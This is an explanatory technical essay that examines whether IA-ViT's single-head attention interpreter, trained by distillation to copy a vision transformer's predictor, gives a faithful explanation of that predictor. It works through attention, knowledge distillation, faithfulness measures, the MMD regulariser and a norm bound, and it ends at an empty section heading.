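# Single-head self-attention as a faithful explanation: can an interpreter that copies a predictor show how it decides?

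## What predictors, interpreters and faithful explanations are

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "goldfish", usually with a probability for every possible label. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with millions of coefficients learned from labelled examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising cows, and reading the coefficients does not reveal one. This is a problem when the picture is a medical scan and a doctor has to decide how far to rely on the answer. Explainable AI tries to provide the reasons for a classifier's output. For images, it often produces an attribution map, which gives each part of the picture a score that is meant to show how much that part mattered to the output.

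*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that analyse a finished classifier from designs that build a readable component into the network. It also describes a classifier as two stages: a feature extractor, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a head, which turns the vectors into a label. Some built-in designs add a second head. The original head, whose output is the decision to be explained, is the predictor. The added head is the interpreter, a simpler model trained to reproduce the predictor's outputs and to supply an explanation of them. *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system of this type, called IA-ViT. Such designs leave open whether an interpreter that gives the same answers as the predictor also uses the same evidence, and how to measure this.

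### From picture to tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design, for machine translation. It works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each word or piece of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to pictures with as few changes as possible, creating the vision transformer.

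A vision transformer first turns a picture into a sequence. One with 16-pixel patches cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 squares, 196 in all. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A learned matrix converts these numbers into a vector of fixed length (also 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest standard version). The network then adds a learned position vector, which records where the square was in the picture. The result is a patch token, which each layer of the network then updates.

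An extra vector, the class token, comes before the 196 patch tokens and corresponds to no part of the image. It starts with the same value for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image comes from the patch tokens. After the last layer, a linear head computes the label scores from the class token alone.

Patch tokens can still carry enough information to name the object. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried leaving out the class token and classifying from the average of the patch tokens. The first attempt did very badly because of the learning rate (the size of the steps in training). With a suitable rate, the two designs performed about equally well. This does not show that a predictor reading the class token relies on that same information.

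### Attention, with one head and with many

Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers. From each token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. It then compares the token's query with the key of every token, its own included, by taking the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. A function called softmax converts these products into positive weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole layer is one formula:

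Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √dₖ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large inputs push softmax into a range where training nearly stalls.

Suppose a picture has three patches and the keys have length 4, so that √dₖ = 2. Let the query of patch 1 be (1, 2, 0, 1), and let the keys of patches 1, 2 and 3 be (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √dₖ gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each of these powers (7.39, 2.72 and 1.00) and divides by the total, 11.11. The resulting weights, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, form the attention matrix's row for patch 1. The queries of patches 2 and 3 give the other two rows.

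Now let the values be (1, 0), (0, 2) and (10, 0). The output for patch 1 is

0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (10, 0) = (1.57, 0.49).

Patch 3 has the smallest weight but supplies 0.90 of the 1.57 in the first entry, because its value is large. An attention weight gives a token's share in the mixture, but the size of the token's contribution also depends on its value. An explanation that only overlays attention weights on a picture therefore leaves out the values.

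The network adds this output to the old token, and then a small network processes each token separately. From then on, patch token 1 also contains information from patches 2 and 3. This is called token mixing, and it starts early. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weights over most of the image, as do most heads in the second half of the network.

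The worked example has a single head, meaning one set of query, key and value matrices and one matrix of weights. Transformer layers normally run several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, then join their outputs end to end and multiply by one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues divided tokens of length 512 among eight heads of length 64, which took about as much computation as one full-width head. They used several heads because a single head forms only one weighted average per token, which blurs together information that several heads could pick up separately.

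More heads make the network harder to read. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every image produces 144 attention matrices, each with 197 rows and columns. To draw a single map for a larger model, Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads in each layer and then multiplied the matrices of all the layers. An interpreter with single-head self-attention has only one matrix, so nothing needs to be combined. But that matrix comes from the interpreter, so any claim that it explains the predictor has to rest on the interpreter's copying of the predictor.

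### How one model copies another

The usual tool for copying is knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to replace models too large to serve many users with small ones. They train a large model, commonly called the teacher, and then train a small one, the student, on the teacher's probabilities. Those probabilities contain more than the correct label. A photograph of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, in their example, but a far tinier one of passing for a carrot. To bring such differences out, they soften the probabilities with a temperature T:

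qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for label i. Say the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005, and the student learns little beyond "BMW". At T = 5 the formula works on 2, 1 and 0 and returns 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same figures as in the attention row above, since the function is the same. Now the order among the wrong answers counts for something in training. The student trains at the teacher's high temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use.

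This worked well on handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues report that a large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one trained on the labels alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one coefficient that made the answer "3" too rare, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

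A teacher network's outputs can transmit much of how it generalises. Hinton and colleagues propose thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that produce it. This view is right for compression, because a user of the small model cares only about its answers, but it is insufficient for explanation, which has to show what the predictor's answer depended on.

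The copies are also inexact. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that a student model's predictions can differ widely from those of the teacher it copies, even when the student is big enough to match the teacher perfectly. In one experiment where both had the same architecture, adding generated pictures to the training set brought the student closer to the teacher, but the student's accuracy on test pictures fell. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often the two models' top answers matched across several datasets and dataset sizes. Higher agreement went with larger gains from distillation, but agreement never reached 100%.

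Copying a model to explain it is an older practice. The copy is called a surrogate, and it has a form that people can read. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's own answers and looks for questions that separate those answers. Where a branch has too few examples left, it generates new ones and queries the network for their labels. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions.

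They scored each tree by its "fidelity", the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classified the same way. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. It differs from accuracy, which measures agreement with the correct labels. On the DNA task, the tree's accuracy was 87.6%, so it agreed with the correct labels more often than with the network.

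A tree for a whole image classifier would be far too large, so *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains one prediction at a time instead. Its method, LIME, divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered version. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation. Such a surrogate needs only local fidelity, meaning that it has to match the classifier near one picture and may be useless elsewhere. Its form also limits what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of present and absent patches cannot explain a classifier that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

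### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

Output agreement is the share of inputs on which the interpreter and the predictor give the same answer. It is a plainer name than "fidelity", which sounds like a verdict on the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the predictor's output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two, and they think this is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real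 grounds. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with none. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite experiments in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender.

An explanation can also be faithful to a classifier while making no sense as an account of the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which has no connection with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. The explanation was useful because it showed that the classifier should not be trusted.

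People's approval of an explanation therefore cannot show that it is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness entirely. They would also test models that their designers call inherently interpretable, because they consider that label a claim that needs proof, and they give attention as one example.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of output agreement as evidence of faithfulness to an assumption, which they find beneath much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that reason in the same way should make the same predictions, so disagreement does count against an interpreter. But using agreement to support a trained interpreter requires the converse, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and an example with two features is enough to disprove it.

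In a hypothetical collection, every picture shows either a cow in a meadow or a camel in a desert. Model A answers "cow" when the picture contains a cow, and model B does so when it contains grass.

| Picture | Cow | Grass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | yes | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel in a desert | no | no | not cow | not cow |
| Cow on a beach | yes | no | cow | not cow |
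| Empty meadow | no | yes | not cow | cow |

A and B give the same output for every picture in the collection, which covers only the first two rows, and adding more pictures of these kinds would not change that. If we use A as the interpreter of B, it will highlight the cow every time. The explanation will look excellent but will be false of B in every case. The models' outputs differ only in the last two rows, which the collection does not contain.

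Trained networks behave like this too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, generated 4,000 training images, each showing a star or a moon. The stars were larger and always lay in the top right or bottom left quarter, while the moons lay in the other two, so shape, size and position predicted the label equally well. Two networks of different design both reached 100% accuracy on these images. The researchers then tested them on 2,000 new images with the shapes scattered over the whole canvas. One network stayed at 100%, but the other dropped to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned position. Since the first network was always right, the second network's accuracy is also the rate at which their outputs agreed: 100% on the training images and 51% on the scattered ones.

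The problem is more the choice of inputs than agreement itself. If two models agreed on every possible picture, including beaches with cows and pictures with pieces cut out, their outputs would depend on the same parts of the input, even if their internal computations differed. An interpreter that has matched its predictor only on ordinary photographs hasn't been tested on such pictures. Both older surrogate methods use unusual inputs to some extent. TREPAN generates examples by drawing each feature's value separately, which breaks up many combinations that always occur together in the training data, and LIME queries the classifier on pictures with parts missing.

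### Deletion and insertion scores

The direct way to find out what a prediction depended on is to change the input and run the predictor again. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use this approach to define two scores for attribution maps. For the deletion score, they remove pixels in the map's order of importance, highest first, and plot the model's probability for its original answer against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve. If the map correctly ranks the important pixels first, the probability drops early and the area is small. For the insertion score, they start with an image stripped of detail and restore pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and the area large.

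Suppose a picture has four patches: the cow's head, its body, grass and sky. The predictor relies mostly on grass, much like model B. Its probability for "cow" is 0.05 with all four patches removed. Grass adds 0.60, the head 0.15, the body 0.10 and the sky nothing, so the complete picture gets 0.90. One map ranks the patches correctly (grass, head, body, sky), while another ranks them as a person might (head, body, grass, sky). The columns show the probability after zero to four patches have been removed or restored.

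| Map and test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass first, deletion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.244 |
| Grass first, insertion | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.706 |
| Cow first, deletion | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.481 |
| Cow first, insertion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.469 |

Each step covers a quarter of the picture, so the area is the sum of four strips, each a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two ends. The first row gives 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.225 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.244. Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get the insertion-deletion gap, which is 0.46 for the map that puts grass first and −0.01 for the one that puts the cow first. The cow-first map should score much lower, even though most people would prefer it, because it is wrong about this predictor.

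The probabilities in the table must come from the predictor. If they had come from an interpreter that relies on the cow, the second map would have scored better, and the result would have described the interpreter rather than the predictor.

In this example the contributions add up, so a map that gains on one test gains as much on the other. Real networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, and the two scores can disagree. The scores also depend on what replaces a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the picture, because an oval region with sharp edges on a plain canvas might lead the classifier to answer "balloon". This weakness affects any test that feeds a model damaged pictures.

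There is no agreed alternative either. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the automatic measures for explanations from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no standard procedure. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation could pass a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, since an explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong somewhere. They ask instead for the degree to which a method is faithful for particular models and kinds of input.

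## How IA-ViT trains an interpreter to copy its predictor

Most surrogates are trained after the classifier they copy. IA-ViT trains its predictor and interpreter together, with a shared feature extractor. Qiang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2023 and revised it in 2025 without changing the basic design. They warn that methods with an external explainer, such as LIME, "might not accurately capture the true predictive mechanism" of a model. The same worry applies to their own interpreter, since it is also a second model with its own parameters, and they use joint training to address it.

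### The observation behind the design

A standard vision transformer classifies an image from the class token and ignores the final patch tokens. Qiang and colleagues noticed that these patch tokens could also be used to identify the object. To support this in the 2023 version, they compared the prediction and attention map from the class token with those from the patch tokens for each of 1,000 images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

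| Comparison of class token and patch tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate at which the top answers match | 0.95 |
| Average distance between the attention maps | 0.0005655 |
| Rank correlation, top 2 labels | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation, top 3 labels | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation, top 4 labels | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, top 5 labels | 0.42 |

The match-rate column has a percent sign in its heading, but the 0.95 reported there must mean 95%. If it meant 0.95%, the answers would have matched on fewer than ten images in 1,000, and the argument would fail.

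The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of label pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.79 for two labels means the order is the same about 90% of the time, and 0.42 for five labels means that about 71% of the pairs are in the same order. So the predictor and interpreter usually rank the same label first, but they agree much less on the order of the labels below it.

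Qiang and colleagues give nothing to compare the distance of 0.00057 between the maps with, such as the distance between the maps of two unrelated photographs. Any map of 196 weights that add up to 1 has a length of at least 1/14, or 0.071, and the distance is less than 1% of that. But two nearly flat maps are always close together, whatever the pictures show. They also don't explain how they got a label or a map from the patch tokens of a model that had no interpreter yet. The 2025 version drops the table but keeps the claim, with an illustration.

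### One image through the network

The feature extractor is ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of labelled photographs. Its 12 layers turn a picture into one class token and 196 patch tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers.

The predictor takes the class token and computes the label scores. This is the answer that a user of IA-ViT receives.

The interpreter takes the 196 patch tokens, and its single attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each, all 768 numbers long. The queries and keys produce a 196 × 196 matrix of attention weights, A. Multiplying A by the matrix of values, V, gives S = AV, which contains a new vector for each patch. A classification head turns these vectors into a second set of label scores, which are used only in training. After training, the interpreter's attention weights, laid over the picture, serve as the explanation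 of the predictor's answer.

Because the predictor and interpreter share a feature extractor, they have less room to diverge than a network and a decision tree built from scratch. But the shared features may include both the shape of a cow and the texture of grass, and the architecture doesn't force the two heads to use the same one.

Layer 12, the last shared layer, computes the final class token and the final patch tokens from the tokens that leave layer 11. The predictor never reads the final patch tokens, so replacing all 196 with noise just before the two heads would change the interpreter's answer but not the predictor's. The interpreter's attention weights therefore do not record any step of the predictor's computation. They belong to a parallel computation on vectors produced by mostly the same earlier computation as the class token. The patch tokens can also attend to the class token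 in every layer, so an interpreter that reads only patch tokens may be using information that the class token had already gathered.

### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Qiang and colleagues add up three of them:

L = β · L_ce + (1 − β) · (L_kd + L_reg)

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. L_kd is the copying loss, a form of knowledge distillation with the predictor as teacher and the interpreter as student. L_reg compares the interpreter's attention with attention inside the extractor. β lies between 0 and 1. L_kd and L_reg share the factor 1 − β, so they always have the same weight.

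| Loss | What it compares | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| L_ce | Predictor's probabilities and the correct labels | Extractor, predictor |
| L_kd | Interpreter's probabilities and the predictor's | Interpreter, extractor, perhaps the predictor's head |
| L_reg | Interpreter's attention maps and the extractor's | Interpreter's queries and keys, extractor |

The interpreter is trained without correct labels. It learns to classify only through the copying loss, which is the only loss that trains its values and head. When the researchers leave that loss out, its accuracy on two-label tasks falls to chance, as expected.

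In the 2023 version, Qiang and colleagues report training for 200 passes through the data in batches of 64 images, with an initial learning rate of 0.03. They kept the model with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. They adjusted β and the distillation temperature τ for each dataset to balance accuracy and interpretability, but they don't give the values or say how they measured interpretability when choosing them, so a reader cannot tell how strongly training favoured copying the predictor.

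#### The printed distillation formula

Hinton and colleagues soften a model's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax. Qiang and colleagues define q as the predictor's probabilities after softmax and p as the interpreter's. The formula they print divides the probabilities themselves:

L_kd = −(τ²/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ/τ) log(pᵢ/τ)

For one image, with the sum running over the labels, this simplifies to

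τ · (−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ) + τ log τ

The expression in brackets is the plain cross-entropy between the two distributions, and τ log τ is a constant that has no effect on training. Taken literally, the formula uses the temperature only to give the copying loss more weight, not to soften the distributions.

This is probably loose notation, since Qiang and colleagues describe the interpreter's distribution as softened and cite Hinton and colleagues for the method. The letter i also stands for a label in the definition of q but an image in the sum, and the 2023 version has no sum. Still, the two readings describe different training. With real softening, the interpreter learns a good deal about how the predictor ranks the wrong answers, while with the printed formula it learns mostly the top answer whenever the predictor is confident.

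#### Who copies whom

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is already trained and only the student changes. IA-ViT trains the teacher (the predictor) and the student (the interpreter) together, and Qiang and colleagues do not say whether they hold the predictor's outputs fixed while computing the copying loss. If they do not, training can reduce the loss by changing either model.

If the predictor gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 and the interpreter gives it 0.2, with "not cow" as the only other label, the cross-entropy is 1.19. It drops to 0.61 if the interpreter moves to 0.7, and almost as far, to 0.64, if the predictor moves to 0.3 instead. The classification loss penalizes the predictor's move when its original answer was right, but doesn't prevent a change in the reasons for that answer.

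Holding the predictor's outputs fixed would not isolate the predictor either, because the copying loss would still reach the shared extractor through the interpreter, and any change to the extractor alters the class token. Qiang and colleagues write that the interpreter provides its insights "without altering the actual prediction". This is true once training is over, but during training the interpreter helps shape the model.

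Adapting to a simple interpreter may make the predictor easier to explain, which a designer might want. But it also makes matching outputs weaker evidence that the interpreter shows how the predictor decides. Training adjusts both models until their answers match, using ordinary photographs in which cows and grass tend to appear together. The models could therefore agree even if one relies on the cow and the other on the grass.

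### From an attention matrix to one map

The interpreter's attention matrix has 38,416 entries, but an attribution map for 196 patches needs only 196 numbers. The interpreter has no class token, so the map can't come from that token's row, as it could in a standard vision transformer. Qiang and colleagues write only that the map comes directly from the attention layer. The obvious choice is to average each column, which gives the average attention each patch receives from all the patches.

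The IA-ViT paper is also unclear about what happens to the attention layer's output. It first describes the head as a single linear layer, kept simple because a more complex one might confuse the information, but its description of the experiments gives the interpreter "two fully connected layers". Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, unless there is a nonlinear function between them, as there normally is. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of weaknesses in transformers, describes the interpreter's head as a multilayer perceptron, which usually means layers with such functions between them. With that kind of head, the label score no longer splits into a sum with one term for each patch.

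Qiang and colleagues also say that they do not aggregate the patch vectors before the head. If they join the vectors end to end, the head receives 150,528 numbers and has separate coefficients for every position in the picture. If they apply the head to each patch separately, they get 196 sets of scores, which they still have to combine.

The IA-ViT paper calls the interpreter's attention layer a "block". Elsewhere in the network, a block includes a bypass that adds each input token to the attention output. If the interpreter has this bypass too, a patch with almost no attention weight still reaches the head through it, and the attention map won't show its contribution.

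Suppose all these doubts resolve in IA-ViT's favour: no bypass, an average over the patch vectors and one linear layer. Then the interpreter's score for label c is

score_c = b_c + Σⱼ aⱼ (w_c · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the average attention to patch j, vⱼ is that patch's value vector, w_c holds the head's coefficients for the label and b_c is a constant. What patch j contributes is the whole product. The map shows only aⱼ.

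Suppose three patches have average attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and w_c · vⱼ for "cow" is 0.2, −1 and 5. Their contributions to the "cow" score are then 0.12, −0.30 and 0.50. The brightest patch on the map adds little, the next brightest lowers the score, and the faintest adds the most. The map would also look the same if someone asked why the answer was not "camel", because the attention weights do not depend on the label.

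In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) make this point about their own vision transformer for medical images, which they also compared with IA-ViT in tests. SAP-ViT classifies an image by passing a weighted sum of the final patch tokens through one linear layer, so its score has the same form as the formula above. They note that a patch's weight alone is not its contribution to a label, because the contribution also depends on the token and the label's coefficients. But in SAP-ViT the model that uses the weights also gives the answer, whereas in IA-ViT even the full products would explain only the interpreter.

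### What the attention regulariser compares

The remaining loss, L_reg, ties the interpreter's map to something the predictor computes. In the extractor's last layer, each of 12 heads gives the class token a set of attention weights over the patches. Qiang and colleagues average these weights over the heads to get one map per image, αᴱ. The interpreter produces its own map, αᴵ. L_reg is meant to make the two maps alike, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same distribution.

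MMD needs a measure of how similar two maps are. Theirs is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a batch of n images, the discrepancy M is

M² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K(αᴵᵢ, αᴵⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K(αᴱᵢ, αᴱⱼ) − (2/n²) Σᵢⱼ K(αᴵᵢ, αᴱⱼ)

M is the average similarity among the interpreter's maps, plus the average similarity among the extractor's maps, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the groups are alike, a map resembles the other group's maps as much as its own group's, so M is near zero.

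The last sum runs over all pairs of images. It compares the interpreter's map for image 1 with the extractor's maps for images 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treats two maps of the same image like any other pair. MMD therefore compares the two collections of maps as a whole, without measuring whether the two maps for any particular image match.

Two images are enough to see the consequence. One shows a cow and the other a goldfish, and each has only two patches. The class token's map is (0.9, 0.1) for the cow and (0.1, 0.9) for the goldfish. An interpreter that swaps the maps gives (0.1, 0.9) for the cow and (0.9, 0.1) for the goldfish, which is as wrong as it could be with these two maps. With σ = 1, the similarity between the maps is exp(−1.28) = 0.278. Each of the three averages is then (1 + 1 + 0.278 + 0.278) / 4 = 0.639, and

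M² = 0.639 + 0.639 − 2 × 0.639 = 0

An interpreter that returned the flat map (0.5, 0.5) for both images would be closer to the correct map each time, yet its M is 0.43. The regulariser therefore penalises this interpreter but not the one that is wrong about both images. In a batch of 64, any reshuffling of the 64 correct maps scores zero.

Training is unlikely to end in such a swap. The interpreter computes its map from the same image's tokens, and the copying loss rewards it for attending to patches that help with that image. The regulariser may well be useful too, since the explanations in IA-ViT's experiments scored better with it than without it. It can teach the interpreter how concentrated the extractor's maps usually are and which areas they favour. If the animal is in the middle of most photographs, for instance, the interpreter's maps will have to favour the middle. But a low L_reg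 does not show that the two maps agree on a given image. A simpler loss, the distance between the two maps of each image, would have tested that directly.

#### Unusual images

Qiang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their choice. They calculate how strongly the regulariser pulls on a single map and find a bound made of terms of the form

g(d) = exp(−d²/σ) · d/σ

where d is the distance to another map. When d is large, g shrinks exponentially. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.90 for maps that are 0.1 apart, 0.41 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.0005 at a distance of 1. A map far from all the others in its batch therefore hardly feels the regulariser. They conclude that the loss helps the model concentrate on high-density areas and ignore the distraction of low-density ones.

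Density in this calculation means how many images in the batch have similar maps. When Qiang and colleagues discuss their example pictures, they write instead of regions with high "information density", and credit the regulariser with making the map concentrate on the object rather than the background. The calculation does not support that claim about parts of a picture. It does imply that an image with an unusual map, perhaps because the predictor used unusual evidence, gets the least correction, even though an explanation would be most useful for such images.

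#### A target with known limits

Even if the regulariser matched the maps image by image, the interpreter would only learn to reproduce the class token's attention in the last layer. Those weights are a real part of the predictor's computation, because they help determine what enters the final class token. But they cover only one of 12 layers and leave out the values, and by the last layer token mixing has spread information among the patches.

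Qiang and colleagues say they add an interpreter because explanations based on attention weights are limited in how faithfully they can show a model's decisions. But a perfect regulariser would produce a copy of the same signal they consider insufficient, and one could read that signal directly from the extractor without an interpreter. They would presumably reply that the copying loss adds what the raw weights lack. That is possible, but the copying loss depends only on answers.

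The interpreter's attention may also influence the extractor's. Qiang and colleagues point out that MMD is symmetric in the two sets of maps, and they describe the regulariser as aligning the extractor's attention with the interpreter's. Unless they hold the extractor's maps fixed, training can lower the loss by changing what the class token attends to.

### The argument from the norm of S

The claim that single-head attention finds the right features also has a theoretical part. It starts from the attention layer's output, S = AV. Qiang and colleagues state that ‖A‖ ≤ 1, and therefore

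‖S‖ = ‖A‖ ‖V‖ cos(A, V) ≤ ‖V‖

Here ‖·‖ is a norm, a measure of size. They reason that optimising S during training makes the attention weights proportional to V and aligns them with its "discriminative features", which distinguish one label from another. S can reach its upper bound only if the vectors in V are eigenvectors of A, meaning that multiplying them by A changes their length but not their direction. From this they conclude that the attention weights give an inherently explainable decomposition of the input.

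The middle expression is the formula for the dot product of two vectors, which does not apply to a product of matrices. A has 196 columns and V has 768, so they have no angle between them in the ordinary sense, and one cannot be proportional to the other. The inequality can still hold without that step, but only for some norms.

#### Whether the bound holds

A common choice is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose all 196 patches put their whole weight on patch 1, so that every row of A is (1, 0, …, 0). Multiplying A by the vector (1, 0, …, 0), of length 1, gives a vector of 196 ones, of length √196 = 14. So ‖A‖ is 14. Softmax weights never reach exactly 1, but they can get arbitrarily close, so ‖A‖ can get arbitrarily close to 14.

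In fact the spectral norm is at most 1 only in the case where the map is useless. Let u be the vector of 196 ones. The rows of A sum to 1, so Au = u. If A stretches no vector, neither does its transpose Aᵀ, and

‖Aᵀu − u‖² = ‖Aᵀu‖² − 2(u · Au) + ‖u‖² ≤ 196 − 392 + 196 = 0

Hence Aᵀu = u, which means the columns of A also sum to 1. Every patch then receives the same total attention, so a map of column averages is flat. If the interpreter gives any patch more total attention than another, the spectral norm exceeds 1.

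The bound does hold for the maximum-row-sum norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The weights in each row of A are positive and sum to 1, so ‖A‖ = 1 and ‖S‖ ≤ ‖V‖. This is a modest result, because each row of S is a weighted average of value vectors, and an average cannot be larger than the largest vector in it.

#### Whether the conclusion follows

If training did make S as large as possible, the interpreter would attend to the patch with the largest value vector, which need not be evidence for any label. Suppose the value vectors are (2, 0) for the cow's head, (1, 1) for grass and (0, 5) for sky, and the interpreter's head uses only the first number as the score for "cow". Attending only to the sky gives the largest output but a "cow" score of 0, while attending only to the cow's head gives a smaller output and a score of 2. Zhang and colleagues mention that some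 tokens in real vision transformers have unusually large norms or take on special roles, and they cite this as a reason not to treat a token as direct evidence about its place in the image.

The example also disproves the statement about eigenvectors. With all the attention on the sky, S reaches its upper bound, but the second column of V, (0, 1, 5), is not an eigenvector of A, because multiplying it by A gives (5, 5, 5), which points in a different direction. A row of V, the value vector of one patch, could not be an eigenvector of A in IA-ViT, because it has 768 entries and A acts on vectors with 196. If A did leave the columns of V unchanged, each column would have to hold the same number for every patch, because all of A's weights are positive. The patches would then have identical values, and it would not matter which of them the interpreter attended to.

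Making S large is not a training objective, since none of the three losses contains ‖S‖. The copying loss penalizes differences between the interpreter's probabilities and the predictor's, so if the predictor gives "cow" 0.7, an interpreter that gives it 0.99 is too high. Reducing this loss sometimes takes a larger S and sometimes a smaller one.

#### A setting where a similar argument works

The same chain of steps, from a bound to eigenvectors to alignment, appears in work on a different kind of network. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, build a classifier from units that each compute a weight vector w(x) from the input x and return the dot product w(x) · x. They rescale w(x) so that its length is at most 1. Then

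w(x) · x = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos θ ≤ ‖x‖

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Both have the same number of entries, so the angle exists and the formula is exact. The output comes closest to the bound when w(x) points in the same direction as x. Since the unit obtains w(x) by applying a linear transform to x and rescaling the result, x must be an eigenvector of that transform to reach it.

The simplest version has one unit for each label, and the unit's output is that label's score. The loss treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so training raises the output for the correct label and lowers the others. Here training does increase the bounded quantity, and the features become discriminative because it does so only for the correct label. Each score is also exactly the sum of every pixel's value times its weight.

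Böhle and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with three handwritten digits. They made 3,072 noisy samples of the three images and trained one unit to maximize its output. The eigenvectors of the unit's transform came out as the original digits.

IA-ViT meets none of the conditions that make this work. Its bounded quantity is a matrix, another head comes between that matrix and the label scores, and its loss rewards matching instead of maximisation. Qiang and colleagues do not cite the 2021 paper, but they cite its successor by the same three researchers, *B-cos Networks* (2022), which uses binary cross-entropy because that loss "directly entails output maximisation".

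*Optimising for Interpretability* (2021), a longer paper on the 2021 design, notes that even in these networks the pull towards alignment vanishes once the classifier is accurate and its outputs are large. In IA-ViT, the copying loss stops changing the interpreter as soon as the interpreter's probabilities match the predictor's, whichever patches it used to produce them.

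## What IA-ViT's own experiments show

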